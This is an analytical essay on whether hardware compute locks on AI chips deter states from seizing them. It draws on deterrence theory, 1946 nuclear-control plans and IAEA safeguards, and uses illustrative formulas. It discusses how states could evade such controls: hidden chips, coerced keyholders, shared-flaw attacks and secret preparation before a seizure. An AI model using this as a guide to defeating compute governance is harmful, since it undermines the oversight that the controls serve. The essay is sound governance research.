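# Does Expected Delay Deter States from Seizing Governed AI Compute?

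## What a compute lock does and what seizing it would take

Governed compute means AI chips whose use depends on continuing permission from parties other than the state or company that holds them. A compute lock is the combination of hardware, software and key arrangements that stops the chips from running without that permission, and each party whose approval counts is a keyholder. AI policy researchers have proposed such locks to enforce limits on AI, because building and running the most capable systems takes large numbers of specialised chips.

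Suppose a government sends troops to seize a data centre on its own territory, where the chips need periodic approval from keyholders abroad to keep running. The soldiers take control of the building, the power supply and the chips, but the keyholders learn of the seizure and stop granting approval. Once the last approval expires, the government cannot use the chips until its engineers defeat the lock, and in the meantime everyone can see what it has done. A government that foresees this might abandon the plan, look for a less visible way to get the same computing power, or send the troops anyway because it expects to defeat the lock before anyone does much in response. How well the lock deters seizure depends on which of these a state would choose.

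### How the lock works

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes scattering thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across each AI chip. Each block controls a minor but necessary function, such as sending packets of data left or right, and performs it only while the block's "usage allowance" is above zero. The allowance is zero when the chip powers on. Once it is positive, it falls by one with each operation the block lets through.

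To top up the allowance, a block generates a single-use random number (a nonce), which the chip's owner sends to whoever authorises use. The authoriser signs the number with a private key and returns the result, a licence valid only for that number. The block checks the signature against a public key fixed in its circuitry and, if the signature is valid, raises the allowance. A thief cannot reuse old licences because each request carries a new number. Taking the chip apart does not reveal the private key either, because the chip stores only the public key, which can check signatures but not make them.

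For a seizure, the most important feature of Petrie's design is that the chips stop by themselves unless they keep receiving signed licences. Petrie chose this default because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to chips in an unknown, shielded place with no internet connection. Keyholders who learn of a seizure only have to stop signing, and a government that cuts the cables to the outside world also cuts off its own supply of licences.

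The lock would not stop seized hardware immediately. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a network fault does not shut down honest users, and whoever takes the building could use the time left on the current licence. A restart sets that allowance to zero, so they would lose the remaining time if the power failed or if they unplugged the racks to move them.

A single authoriser would be an obvious target for theft or threats, so Petrie proposes a quorum, in which several independent parties must cooperate before anyone can use the signing keys. If any five of seven keyholders can authorise use, a government that controls two still needs three more, and any three who refuse can stop the chips. With $n$ keyholders and a threshold of $k$, a seizing state needs $k$ approvals, and $n-k+1$ refusals block it. Raising $k$ makes seizure harder, but it also lets fewer hostile or careless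 keyholders shut down a lawful user. If all seven must approve, a single keyholder can do this. Petrie says the design must also prevent the blocking of legitimate use, and a state that feared being blocked would have a reason to want the lock removed.

Seizing the building is easier than unlocking the chips. To unlock them, the state must either persuade, coerce or steal from enough keyholders, or break the lock on the chips themselves. Petrie estimates that each block of the lock needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would fill roughly half a per cent of an H100, the NVIDIA data-centre chip with 80 billion transistors. An attacker has to disable most of the blocks on a chip without damaging the ordinary logic beside them. The design aims to protect against the unlocking of 10,000 chips or more. At 10,000 blocks per chip, an attacker would have to disable more than half of at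 least 100 million blocks.

That number holds only if each block takes separate work to open. A flaw in the common design, a break in the cryptography or a stolen signing key could open many blocks at once. Petrie lists all of these as possible attacks and proposes countering them with audits, several different block designs on one chip and separate keys for separate batches.

### What exists today

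The compute lock is a proposal, and no AI chip on public sale appears to work this way. NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, wrote in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (August 2025) that its processors "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, July 2025) graded the technical readiness of about three dozen measures for restraining AI. It gave monitoring or restricting chips through hardware features its lowest grade, which is for measures that don't yet have a working prototype.

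Legislation to track chips has advanced in 2026. The Chip Security Act, an American bill to stop AI chips being smuggled to China, cleared the House Foreign Affairs Committee in March, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). By November it was one of three chip measures that Congress might add to the annual defence bill, according to Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026). The draft would require companies to establish where chips are through inspections, attestations or location signals from the chips. The industry's trade association called the mandates potentially infeasible, but Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's representatives privately told Bill Foster, a cosponsor,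 that the company could meet them.

On 30 November NVIDIA announced closer oversight of the sale, deployment and use of its products worldwide. It will require some overseas cloud providers to verify the location of their chips, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026).

None of this locks the chips. *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page supporting the bill, quotes a clause that bars reading the text as requiring a "kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Location checks would not detect the seizure described above, because the chips would still be where their owner had declared them to be.

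Barnett and colleagues give their highest readiness grade to continuous monitoring of data centres and to building-level restrictions imposed by operators. However, whoever seizes a building also gains control of the safeguards inside it. Governments could therefore make a seizure visible fairly soon, but delaying its benefits to the seizing state would still require new chips. Petrie expects these to take years to design and manufacture, and longer to replace the chips already in use.

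### Which states might try

The host state in the opening example is a government with foreign-owned data centres on its soil. The Trump administration announced agreements in May 2025 to build very large ones in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) describes how such a host could use its laws to compel a company to disclose data or change its operations, or exploit the fact that the owner cannot cheaply move out. It does not discuss the most extreme step, sending in troops. Such a host has the land, the electricity and the police, but it probably lacks engineers who know the chips well enough to defeat a lock. By seizing the chips, it would also be robbing the suppliers it depends on for the next generation of hardware.

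A state that is party to an agreement on AI may already own the chips it would seize. Barnett and colleagues describe plans in which governments jointly halt or restrict dangerous AI work, gather their chips in a small number of registered data centres and inspect one another. A state that took back its own chips would be breaking the agreement rather than stealing. It might also hold one of the keys, since Petrie mentions the members of such an agreement as possible authorisers. And it could have the technical abilities of the hardest opponent in Petrie's analysis, a state that may have helped design and make the chips and may know secret weaknesses in the cryptography.

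A national leadership might also move against its own country's institutions, taking data centres away from the companies, regulators or courts that are supposed to control them. Barnett and colleagues count an extreme concentration of power, up to authoritarian rule that nobody can dislodge, among the four dangers a halt should address. A quorum is weakest in this case. If the keyholders are domestic regulators, another possibility Petrie mentions, the leadership can dismiss them, arrest them or replace them with friends. Foreign keyholders would be harder to reach, but few governments would willingly let other governments switch off their computing. Such a leadership has to worry about its own officers, judges and voters, rather than mainly about foreign governments, as a host that seizes chips does.

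Any of these states could act openly or secretly. In an open seizure, a state takes physical control of governed chips and others notice at once or very soon. Data centres lend themselves to open seizure because they are, as Brookings puts it, "costly to conceal". A covert route reaches the same end in secret, for example by keeping undeclared chips or working on the lock before the troops go in. Petrie is mainly concerned with a private group that has about a billion dollars and unlocks chips secretly. Petrie calls a state doing so openly the "ambitious" threat model, which puts open seizure at the outer limit of what the design is meant to withstand.

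### Denial, punishment and delay

The terms for asking whether a lock would deter such a state come largely from Glenn Snyder, an American political scientist who distinguished two kinds of deterrence in a 1959 Princeton monograph. Snyder's *Deterrence and Defense* (1961) then tried to combine deterring an attack and defending against one in a single framework. Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making the actor expect it to fail or yield too little. In Snyder's Cold War setting, that meant having forces able to stop an enemy from taking territory. Deterrence by punishment discourages an act by making the actor expect harm afterwards, which in that setting meant nuclear retaliation.

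According to Yamashita's *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, which draws on Snyder's 1959 monograph, a threat of denial is usually likely to be carried out, does limited damage and is easy for the threatened state to calculate, while a threat of punishment is less likely to be carried out, does great damage and is hard to calculate.

A lock that nobody could ever break would be pure denial. The seized chips would be scrap, and it would hardly matter what anyone else did. Real locks deny use for a time (how long is in dispute), and a state that waits long enough gets what it came for. Whether the wait puts it off therefore depends partly on what happens during the wait. Yamashita gives a formula, which he credits to the political scientist Alexander George, that helps to show how. An aggressor is likely to hold back when

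$$p(C+R) > (1-p)B,$$

where $p$ is the probability that others retaliate, $C$ the cost to the aggressor, $R$ the damage it expects to suffer and $B$ the benefit of success. Rearranged, the probability of retaliation has to exceed $B/(B+C+R)$.

Take invented figures. If immediate use of the chips is worth 100 to a state, and retaliation would cost it 50 in all, the state holds back only when it puts the chance of retaliation above two in three. Now add a lock. By the time the chips run again they have aged and rivals have moved ahead, so that the prize is worth only 50, and a chance of one in two is enough. That is the denial in delay: it shrinks $B$. Delay also gives others a response window, the time between learning of the attempt and its paying off, and if they are likely to use it then $p$ goes up. Should the state be sure that nobody will act, $p$ is zero, and by this formula no wait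 deters it as long as something of value remains at the end. (The formula leaves out what the state spends on the seizure and on breaking the lock, which it pays whatever others do, and which could tip a close decision.)

What others do during the window can be either punishment or denial, in Snyder's terms. Sanctions are punishment, while cutting the data centre's power or destroying the chips is denial, because it prevents the use that the state was waiting for. Snyder conceded that nobody can draw "an absolutely sharp distinction" between the two functions, and a lock illustrates this because it gives others time for both.

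Snyder also used the phrase "deterrent value" for the effect of military forces in making enemy moves less likely by influencing the enemy's intentions. He distinguished this from defence, which reduces the enemy's capabilities. The same equipment can serve both purposes. *Beyond deterrence* (2023), a study of denial strategies, cites Snyder for the point that the means of denial remain useful for defence once deterrence has failed.

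Delay has the same two uses. Its deterrent value is the reduction in attempts that comes from expecting it. Its value once under way is the reduction in successful attempts that comes from delay after an attempt has started. The chance of a successful seizure is the product of two probabilities,

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{attempt}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{attempt}),$$

and deterrent value lowers the first factor while value once under way lowers the second. If a lock cut the chance of an attempt from 20 to 15 per cent, and the chance that an attempt succeeds from 80 to 40 per cent, the overall risk would fall from 16 to 6 per cent, with most of the improvement coming after the troops had moved.

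A lock's deterrent value depends on what the state believes before a seizure, so a weak lock can still be a strong deterrent if the state believes it is hard to break. Its value once a seizure is under way depends on how long the chips actually stay unusable and on what others do in that time. A lock that would hold for a year does nothing to deter a government whose engineers have promised to open it in a week, though it may still make the seizure fail.

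## The case that expected delay deters

A government has to decide whether to seize governed chips before it knows the outcome. On the optimistic view, few governments would seize them if they expected the hardware to be unusable for months while everyone knew what they had done. No government has ever had the opportunity, so this view rests on older arguments about nuclear plants and on calculations of what a government could expect to gain or lose.

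### Atomic plants on national soil

In early 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and its State Department asked five consultants how the world might control the technology before other countries built bombs too. Their answer, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and thorium and run every plant able to make material for a bomb. Historians call it the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, after Dean Acheson, who headed the State Department committee, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the consultants.

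The consultants had rejected leaving the plants to nations and sending inspectors. A reactor that makes power also makes plutonium, so an inspector would have to guess what its owner intended. Under international ownership, only the Authority could legally mine uranium or run such a reactor, whatever the purpose, so nobody would need to guess. The consultants wrote in the *Acheson-Lilienthal Report* that they could think of no clearer sign of danger than "interference with the operation of an international plant".

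The consultants admitted, though, that any country hosting a plant could seize it. They thought a United Nations guard might be desirable but would be little more than a token against the host's own army. In their view, the plants would be protected by the position that the host and every other country would be in immediately after a seizure.

The *Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed spreading plants and stockpiles among nations in a "strategic balance", so that if one country seized its share, others would still have similar plants on their own soil. It also proposed making each plant less worth seizing. Stockpiles would be small, and the material in them would be diluted or "denatured", which meant mixing it with something that made it unsuitable for bombs until another complex installation removed it. Under these conditions, according to the report, a seizing state would still need a year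 or more to make enough weapons to influence the outcome of a war. With the safer power reactors that nations could run under licence, it would need two or three years to make even a small number of weapons.

A seizure would therefore bring no immediate military advantage, and it would be "an instantaneous dramatic danger signal". The *Acheson-Lilienthal Report* argues that the security of the whole plan depends on this combination. According to the report, seizing a plant would show warlike intent, and other nations could then act "either alone or in concert".

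A compute lock would put a seizing state in much the same position, and the keyholders could stop signing licences without first working out what its soldiers intended. The lock could also improve on the 1946 plan in one respect. Under that plan, a country responding to a seizure would have had to take over its own local plant and begin the same long conversion, so at best it would have kept pace with the seizing state. Keyholders could license idle chips in other countries on the day of the seizure, and those countries would be using them while the seizing state was still trying to defeat the lock.

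Three months later, Bernard Baruch, President Truman's negotiator at the United Nations, drew a much gloomier conclusion from the same estimate of time. When he presented *The Baruch Plan* (1946) there in June, he reckoned that a state which seized a plant might have a bomb in 12 months, and perhaps much sooner if it had prepared in secret. The consultants had counted that year as time for others to act, but Baruch expected governments to spend it arguing. "The bomb does not wait upon debate", he told the delegates. He wanted them to agree in advance on penalties that no great power could veto, for a list of offences that included seizing any of the Authority's plants.

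The US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* says the consultants deliberately left out punishment because they did not want terms that suggested mistrust of the Soviet Union. This left a gap in their argument, since a danger signal deters a government only if it expects others to respond. Baruch may not have filled that gap. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) suggests that the veto he fought over was probably worthless strategically, because once the scheme had broken down, the only real sanction would have been a threat of war.

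Zaidi and Dafoe also point out that denaturing, as the consultants understood it, is not technically possible, so some of the delay the consultants were counting on did not exist. The consultants were about as well informed as anyone at the time, and one of them, Robert Oppenheimer, had run the laboratory that built the bomb. Designers of a compute lock ought therefore to be cautious about their own estimates.

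No state ever had the chance to test the argument. The Soviet Union abstained when the United Nations commission voted on Baruch's proposal in December 1946, and the plan had failed within weeks. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that some writers on AI have since revived the 1946 idea of international control, while most treat its failure as a warning. But the plan failed before any agreement was reached, so its failure is not evidence of whether a country that had accepted such a plant would later have sent troops into it.

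### The risk of early detection

A version of the argument did become part of a working system. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to check that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. It negotiates its agreements under the Non-Proliferation Treaty from a standard text, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (INFCIRC/153, 1972). Paragraph 28 sets two aims: the timely detection of any diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material, and "deterrence of such diversion by the risk of early detection".

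This relies more on exposure than the 1946 plan did. The plants and the material stay in national hands, and the consultants had seen no prospect of security in that arrangement. Inspectors cannot physically stop a state from taking what it already holds, so any deterrence has to come from the state's expectation that others will find out while they still have time to act.

The agency has tried to say how much time that is. Its measure of a significant quantity, which the IAEA sets at eight kilograms for plutonium, is roughly what a first bomb would need. As Roberts, in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows*, explains, its timeliness goals ask whether inspectors could detect the loss of that much material within the minimum time needed to make a bomb. If conversion takes $T$ months and detection takes $D$, the response window is

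$$W = T - D.$$

If a state needs three months to turn stolen plutonium into a weapon and inspectors notice after two, other governments have one month to respond. In an open seizure of governed chips, the detection time $D$ is close to zero, so they have nearly the whole delay. The compute lock compares well here with nuclear safeguards, where much of the effort goes into detection.

Paragraph 28 also covers diversion "for purposes unknown". The IAEA regards those words as very important in practice, because they mean it does not have to show that missing material went into a bomb. As under the rule of 1946, the act itself is the violation. An agreement on governed compute could do the same by treating any tampering with a lock as a breach, so that a government could not gain weeks by claiming that its troops were there to protect the building.

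Governments mostly decide what happens after detection. The agreement guarantees that others will know, but not that they will act. Under paragraphs 18 and 19, the agency's Board can call on a state to take urgent steps without delay. If the Board cannot verify that nothing has gone missing, it may report to member states and the UN Security Council, as its Statute provides.

Paragraph 28 gives the case some support, because it shows that governments were willing to build a worldwide system partly on the idea that early exposure deters. But an aim written into an agreement is not evidence that states respond to it. In a later explanation of its work, the IAEA called safeguards a warning system and a deterrent, but added that this mattered "in very few cases, if any". Jennekens and Lovett (1989), in *The Role of Timeliness in IAEA Safeguards*, reported that many member states were by then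 putting more emphasis on assurance that nobody was diverting material than on deterring those who might. Roberts finds little evidence that the agency has prevented a diversion in time.

A defender of deterrence can answer Roberts that if a government drops the idea because it expects inspectors to catch it, there is no diversion to prevent. This is a fair answer to the objection, but it isn't evidence for deterrence, because a government that never wanted a bomb wouldn't attempt a diversion either.

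### The decision as a formula

The reasoning of 1946 and of paragraph 28 can go into a single expression. It is an illustration with invented numbers, useful for seeing which parts of the argument carry the weight, and it forecasts nothing. Suppose a state has two options. If it complies with the agreement it gets 0. If it seizes the chips openly and expects a delay of $T$ months before it can use them, the seizure is worth

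$$U(T) = V e^{-(r+h)T} - L\left(1 - e^{-hT}\right) - C.$$

$V$ is what the chips would be worth if the state could use them at once. Their value falls at a rate $r$ each month as they age and rivals move ahead. Others stop the attempt at a monthly rate $h$, whether by bombing the data centre, cutting its power or forcing the government to return it. The chance that nobody has stopped the attempt after $T$ months is $e^{-hT}$, in which case the state collects $V e^{-rT}$. Otherwise, with probability $1 - e^{-hT}$, it gets nothing and suffers a loss $L$. $C$ is the harm it suffers from exposure in either case, such as broken contracts and the end of chip deliveries.

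George's formula, introduced earlier through Yamashita, took the probability of retaliation as given. Here the probability grows with the delay, so a lock could turn a weak threat into a serious one. A bold government might risk a 10 per cent chance of being stopped in any one month, but a year's delay raises that chance to about 70 per cent.

Suppose $V = 100$, $r = 0.03$, $h = 0.10$, $L = 40$ and $C = 10$. With no lock, the seizure is worth 90. The table shows its value for three delays, first with these numbers and then with $h = 0$, for a state that is sure nobody will act.

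| Expected delay | Chance that others stop it ($h$ = 0.10) | Value of seizing ($h$ = 0.10) | Value of seizing ($h$ = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 10% | 74 | 87 |
| 6 months | 45% | 18 | 74 |
| 12 months | 70% | −17 | 60 |

In the third column, the value of seizure falls to zero at a delay of about eight and a half months, so a state that expects a longer delay does better to comply. In the last column, seizure still brings a net gain of 60 with a year's delay, and the gain stays positive until the delay reaches about 77 months, or more than six years.

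The difference between the columns shows that delay deters mainly by giving others time to act. A year's delay lowers the value of the seizure by about 107, from 90 to −17. Only 30 of that comes from the chips losing value while the state waits. The other 77 comes from what others may do in the meantime. About 49 of it reflects the chance that they deprive the state of the prize, which is deterrence by denial, and about 28 reflects the loss the state would then suffer, which is mostly punishment. If nobody were going to respond, the seizure would still be worth about 60 after a year's delay.

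If others would respond to a seizure, delay can deter a state even when the chips are very valuable. Making the chips worth ten times as much raises the break-even delay from eight and a half months to just under 24. If nobody would respond, the same change raises it from 77 months to more than 150. In the formula, a steady chance of being stopped compounds each month, while the value of the chips, however large, does not grow. This gives some reason to doubt the assumption, common among people who expect advanced AI to be enormously valuable, that no ordinary obstacle could hold back a determined state.

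A faster response by others and a longer delay can also substitute for each other. With $h$ at 0.20, a lock that holds for less than five months is enough if others act at twice the rate, but it has to hold for nearly 15 months if they act at half the rate. Diplomats who agree beforehand on how to respond might therefore contribute as much as chip designers who double the strength of the lock. This was essentially Baruch's case for fixing the penalties in advance.

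The formula omits a lot. For example, the state may misjudge $T$ or $h$, and a real government might prefer a covert route to either option.

### States that the argument would not hold back

Even if we accept the argument's reasoning, it works better for some states than for others. The next table changes one assumption at a time and shows the delay at which open seizure is no longer worth more than complying.

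| Change to the example | Break-even delay |
|---|---|
| None | 8.5 months |
| Exposure costs much more ($C$ = 60) | 2.8 months |
| The prize keeps its value ($r$ = 0) | 10.3 months |
| The state suffers no extra loss if stopped ($L$ = 0) | 17.7 months |
| Complying is worth −30 | 16.2 months |
| Complying is worth −60 | No delay is enough |

A state that hosts foreign-owned data centres is the easiest to deter, because it depends on the suppliers it would be stealing from. Its $C$ is large, so a lock that holds for three months could be enough to deter it. The 1946 consultants would have recognised this case, though they worried more about great powers.

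A great power with nuclear weapons is much harder to deter. Others would hesitate to bomb its data centres or cut its power lines, so both $h$ and $L$ are small. With $h$ at 0.02 and $L$ at zero, the delay would have to reach 46 months to deter it. If Zaidi and Dafoe are right that the last sanction in such a breakdown is a threat of war, other states would be least willing to use it against this kind of state. The consultants relied on the balance of plants to protect other countries without requiring them to stop anybody. That approach carries over to chips only if those countries have a comparable number of governed chips and the keyholders are ready to license them.

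The agreement itself weakens the deterrent effect of delay, because it lowers $r$, the rate at which the prize loses value. In an open race, chips that sit idle for a year lose much of their value because rivals have moved on. Under the kind of halt that Barnett and colleagues describe, rivals stand still too, so a state that breaks out after a year's delay is still ahead of everyone who kept to the agreement, and $r$ falls towards zero. In the example, this adds less than two months to the break-even delay, because others are still likely to intervene. Where intervention is unlikely, delay no longer reduces the value of the seizure, which stays at 90 however long the lock holds.

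The analysis so far has assumed that complying is worth zero or more, or at least not much less. The hardest case is a leadership that expects to lose power anyway. Suppose a ruler expects to go to prison after a coming election or coup, and seizing the chips offers some chance of escape. Because the ruler already expects prison if he complies, no one can add it as a penalty for seizing. In the formula, the value of seizing can never fall below $-(L+C)$, however long the delay, because the worst outcome is that others stop the attempt and the state incurs both $L$ and $C$. In the example that floor is −50, so a leadership that rates its prospects under compliance at −60 will go ahead whether the lock holds for a week or a decade.

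A lock can still deter such leaders because they are short of time. If a ruler will be gone in three months and the chips take 12 months to become usable, the computing power arrives too late to help. A desperate leader remains dangerous if he expects the seizure itself to help, perhaps by rallying supporters or by giving the government something to bargain with, because a compute lock does not delay those benefits. Davis, an analyst at RAND, used decision models to study what would influence potential aggressors against weaker states, and included factors specific to individual leaders. An agreement that relies on a single break-even delay for all governments ignores those factors.

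Fear can have a similar effect on a government that is otherwise secure. A state that expects its rival to seize chips first rates compliance below zero, because complying may mean being left behind. If it rates compliance at −30, the delay must be 16 months to deter it, nearly twice as long as in the original example. The consultants wanted plants in many countries partly so that nations afraid of the United States would feel less need for secret programmes. Locks on every country's chips could reduce the same fear, provided each government believed that its rival's lock was as hard to break as its own.

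The formula also assumes that the chance of being stopped stays the same from month to month. This assumption is least plausible when a national leadership moves against its own country's institutions, because it can spend the delay replacing the people who might stop it. If the monthly rate is 0.10 for the first three months and zero once the leadership has its own people in place, the chance of being stopped never rises above 26 per cent. The lock would then have to hold for about 43 months before the seizure stopped being worthwhile.

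## The case that expected delay sends a state to a covert route

A government that decides against an open seizure may still want the computing power. Because the lock has made open seizure slow and public, the government will look at other ways to get it. Pessimists about deterrence expect many governments to find an acceptable one, in which case the lock would mostly change how states cheat.

A blocked state can comply with the agreement, seize the chips openly and wait out the delay, or take a covert route to the same end. The lock adds deterrence only when it moves a state from open seizure to compliance. A state that goes covert is still making an attempt, and other governments may learn of it months or years later than they would have learned of an open seizure.

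### Ways round the lock

The simplest covert route is to use chips without locks. Because Petrie's lockable chips are still years away, any agreement signed soon would begin with millions of ordinary chips already in the world. A state could leave some of its own off the list it gives inspectors, or buy more through intermediaries before anyone starts counting.

Smugglers already move chips on a large scale. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that they brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, in breach of American export controls. (An H100-equivalent is computing capacity equal to one H100.) The median estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of China's AI computing power. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, so if the median is right, more than half of the smuggled capacity is missing from the public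 record. C4ADS (2026), an American research group that investigates illicit trade, traced 50 shipments of restricted NVIDIA chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China. Those shipments are a tiny part of the total Epoch AI estimates.

Smuggling is an imperfect guide to what a state could hide under an AI agreement. The smugglers had to deceive exporters and customs officers, but once the chips were in China, no foreign inspector had the right to enter the buildings that housed them. A state that cheated on an agreement would have to run hidden chips for years while inspectors looked for them.

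A state might spread its chips over many small sites to make them harder to find. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) finds that developers could train large models this way, but much less efficiently and at a cost that rises sharply with scale. It recommends chip tracking, forensic accounting and whistleblowing to catch such developers.

Other covert routes still use the governed chips. Before it sends in troops, a state could threaten or bribe keyholders, or offer their governments something in exchange for their cooperation. If enough keyholders secretly agree to keep signing, the lock causes no delay. The quorum gives some protection, because any keyholder the state approaches might report it. In the earlier five-of-seven example, a state that controls two keyholders has to approach three more. If each of those three has a 10 per cent chance of reporting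 the approach, there is a 27 per cent chance that at least one will. For a state that controls none and has to approach five, the chance is 41 per cent.

A state could also work in secret on breaking the lock while appearing to comply, and send troops to seize the compute only when its engineers expect to finish soon afterwards. The seizure would still be open, but most of the delay would already have passed.

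Different states will prefer different routes. A great power that has signed an agreement has its own engineers, chips and territory, so it could hide hardware or try to defeat the lock. A government that hosts foreign-owned data centres probably lacks the engineers, and might find it easier to influence a keyholder than to tamper with a chip. A national leadership moving against its own institutions may have little need for secrecy, since replacing a regulator with an ally can look like an ordinary appointment.

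### The path least likely to be detected

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, give a general reason to expect states to switch routes. They divide the job of checking rules on large-scale AI into four tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that a state describes its declared uses of AI chips accurately, that those uses are permitted, that the state makes no undeclared use of the data centres it has declared, and that it has no undeclared data centres. A state that wants to cheat has to get past only one of these checks, and if it is rational it will pick the one least likely to expose it. The chance of detecting a violation is then

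$$P(\text{detection}) = \min(p_1, p_2, p_3, p_4),$$

where each $p$ is the chance that inspectors detect a violation of one kind.

Suppose inspectors would catch 60 per cent of attempts to misuse a declared data centre but only 20 per cent of attempts to run a hidden one. A careful cheat would choose the hidden one, so if a lock with a good alarm raised the detection rate at the declared data centre to 95 per cent, the chance of catching that cheat would still be 20 per cent.

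Current proposals have a similar imbalance. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that they pay more attention to controlling monitored chips than to finding hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten also expect that as dangerous AI needs less computing power, the search for hidden chips will be the first part of enforcement to fail.

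Baker and colleagues also caution that a state may accept a greater risk of detection if the safer path costs too much, and that it may combine small violations of several kinds into a large one. The first point matters here because a hidden data centre is likely to hold far fewer chips than a state could seize, so the state has to weigh the number of chips it would gain as well as the chance of detection.

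### When hiding is worth more than complying

The earlier formula for open seizure, $U(T)$, can be extended to do this. In that example the chips were worth 100 if the state could use them at once, and complying was worth zero.

Now give the same state the option of a covert programme, worth

$$U_{\text{covert}} = (1-q)V_c - qL_c - K.$$

Here $q$ is the chance that others detect the programme before it pays off, $V_c$ is the prize if they don't, $L_c$ is the loss if they do, and $K$ is the cost of running it. Suppose the prize is 30, the loss is 40 and the cost is 5. The prize is set at 30 because the state can hide only a small part of what it could seize. The programme is then worth $25 - 70q$, which beats complying if the chance of detection is below about 36 per cent. If that chance is 20 per cent, the programme is worth 11.

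The length of the delay does not appear in this expression, so the covert programme is still worth 11 when a stronger lock makes open seizure less attractive. The state therefore prefers open seizure if it expects a delay of less than about seven months, and a covert programme if it expects a longer one. If it had no covert option, it would comply once the expected delay passed eight and a half months, but with that option it does not comply however strong the lock is.

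The lock still leads the state to settle for a prize of 30 instead of 100, but other governments lose the warning that an open seizure would have given them. Whether they are better off depends on how much harm the state could do with the smaller amount of computing power, and on whether they would have acted on the warning.

Better detection can deter the covert programme, which a stronger lock can't. If the chance of discovery rises from 20 to 40 per cent, the programme's value to the state falls to −3, and the state complies as long as it also expects a delay of more than eight and a half months. Once a lock holds for about seven months, a government might deter more by spending its money on looking for hidden chips than on strengthening the lock.

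### Preparing first, seizing later

Secret preparation is more troubling for defenders of the lock, because the state still gets the full prize. Suppose it can cut the delay after a seizure from 12 months to three by working on the lock beforehand. Others discover the work 30 per cent of the time, in which case the state loses 40 and never gets to seize anything. An open seizure with a three-month delay is worth about 47, so the whole plan is worth

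$$0.7 \times 47 - 0.3 \times 40 \approx 21.$$

With preparation, a seizure is worth 21 to this state instead of −17, so the lock no longer deters the state. Subtracting 5 for the preparation, the same amount as for the covert programme, lowers the value to 16, which is still well above zero. Without that deduction, complying becomes the better choice only if others discover the preparation more than 54 per cent of the time.

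The engineers' work on the lock may take as long as before, but most of it now happens before anyone is alarmed. After the troops move, others have 3 months to respond instead of 12, and their chance of stopping the attempt falls from 70 to 26 per cent.

The next table compares the three ways of cheating at different lock strengths. It assumes that preparation always cuts the delay to a quarter of its original length and carries a 30 per cent risk of discovery, and that the covert programme carries a 20 per cent risk.

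| Expected delay without preparation | Open seizure | Preparation, then seizure | Covert programme | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 47 | 42 | 11 | Seize openly |
| 6 months | 18 | 35 | 11 | Prepare, then seize |
| 12 months | −17 | 21 | 11 | Prepare, then seize |
| 24 months | −42 | 0 | 11 | Covert programme |

As the lock gets stronger, the state's best choice changes from open seizure to prepared seizure, and then to a covert programme that avoids the lock. Complying is never its best choice. The numbers are invented, so the months at which it switches mean little. The order would be the same for many other numbers, because a longer delay harms open seizure most, prepared seizure less and the covert programme not at all.

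A lot depends on the assumption that preparation cuts the delay by a fixed proportion. This is reasonable if each chip takes separate work to unlock, because much of that work has to wait until the state holds the chips. Doubling the strength of the lock then also doubles the delay that remains after preparation, and a 24-month lock makes preparation worth almost nothing. But if the chips share a weakness, a state could do nearly all the work in advance. If three months of delay remain however strong the lock was meant to be, preparation is still worth 21 and a stronger lock adds no deterrence. Petrie's audits and varied block designs aim to stop one flaw from opening many blocks, so they may deter a patient state more effectively than adding more blocks would.

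### How much a state could hide

The value of the covert programme in the example depends on guesses about how much computing power a state could hide and how likely others are to find it. Koopmanschap and Barten offer some evidence on both. They conclude that inspectors could find most data centres of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody had tried to conceal them. With active concealment, inspectors could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000, although a site at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. They also count 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, of which 15.7 million can be traced to an owner through public sources. They expect that investigators could trace many of the others too, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. These estimates come from open research, and intelligence agencies may do better.

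The most detailed estimates come from *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI development and to put almost all of their chips in data centres that the other side's auditors can inspect. In a supplement on covert projects, the group assumes that China makes a competent effort to divert chips, starting a year before the deal, and that the United States makes competent efforts to prevent it. The group estimates that China could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power (an 80 per cent interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The median is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, not adjusted for the chance that others later detect the project.

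That is more than twice Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling into China up to 2025. But the scenario assumes the world will have about 200 million H100-equivalents by the start of 2029, so this hidden stock would be less than 1 per cent of the total.

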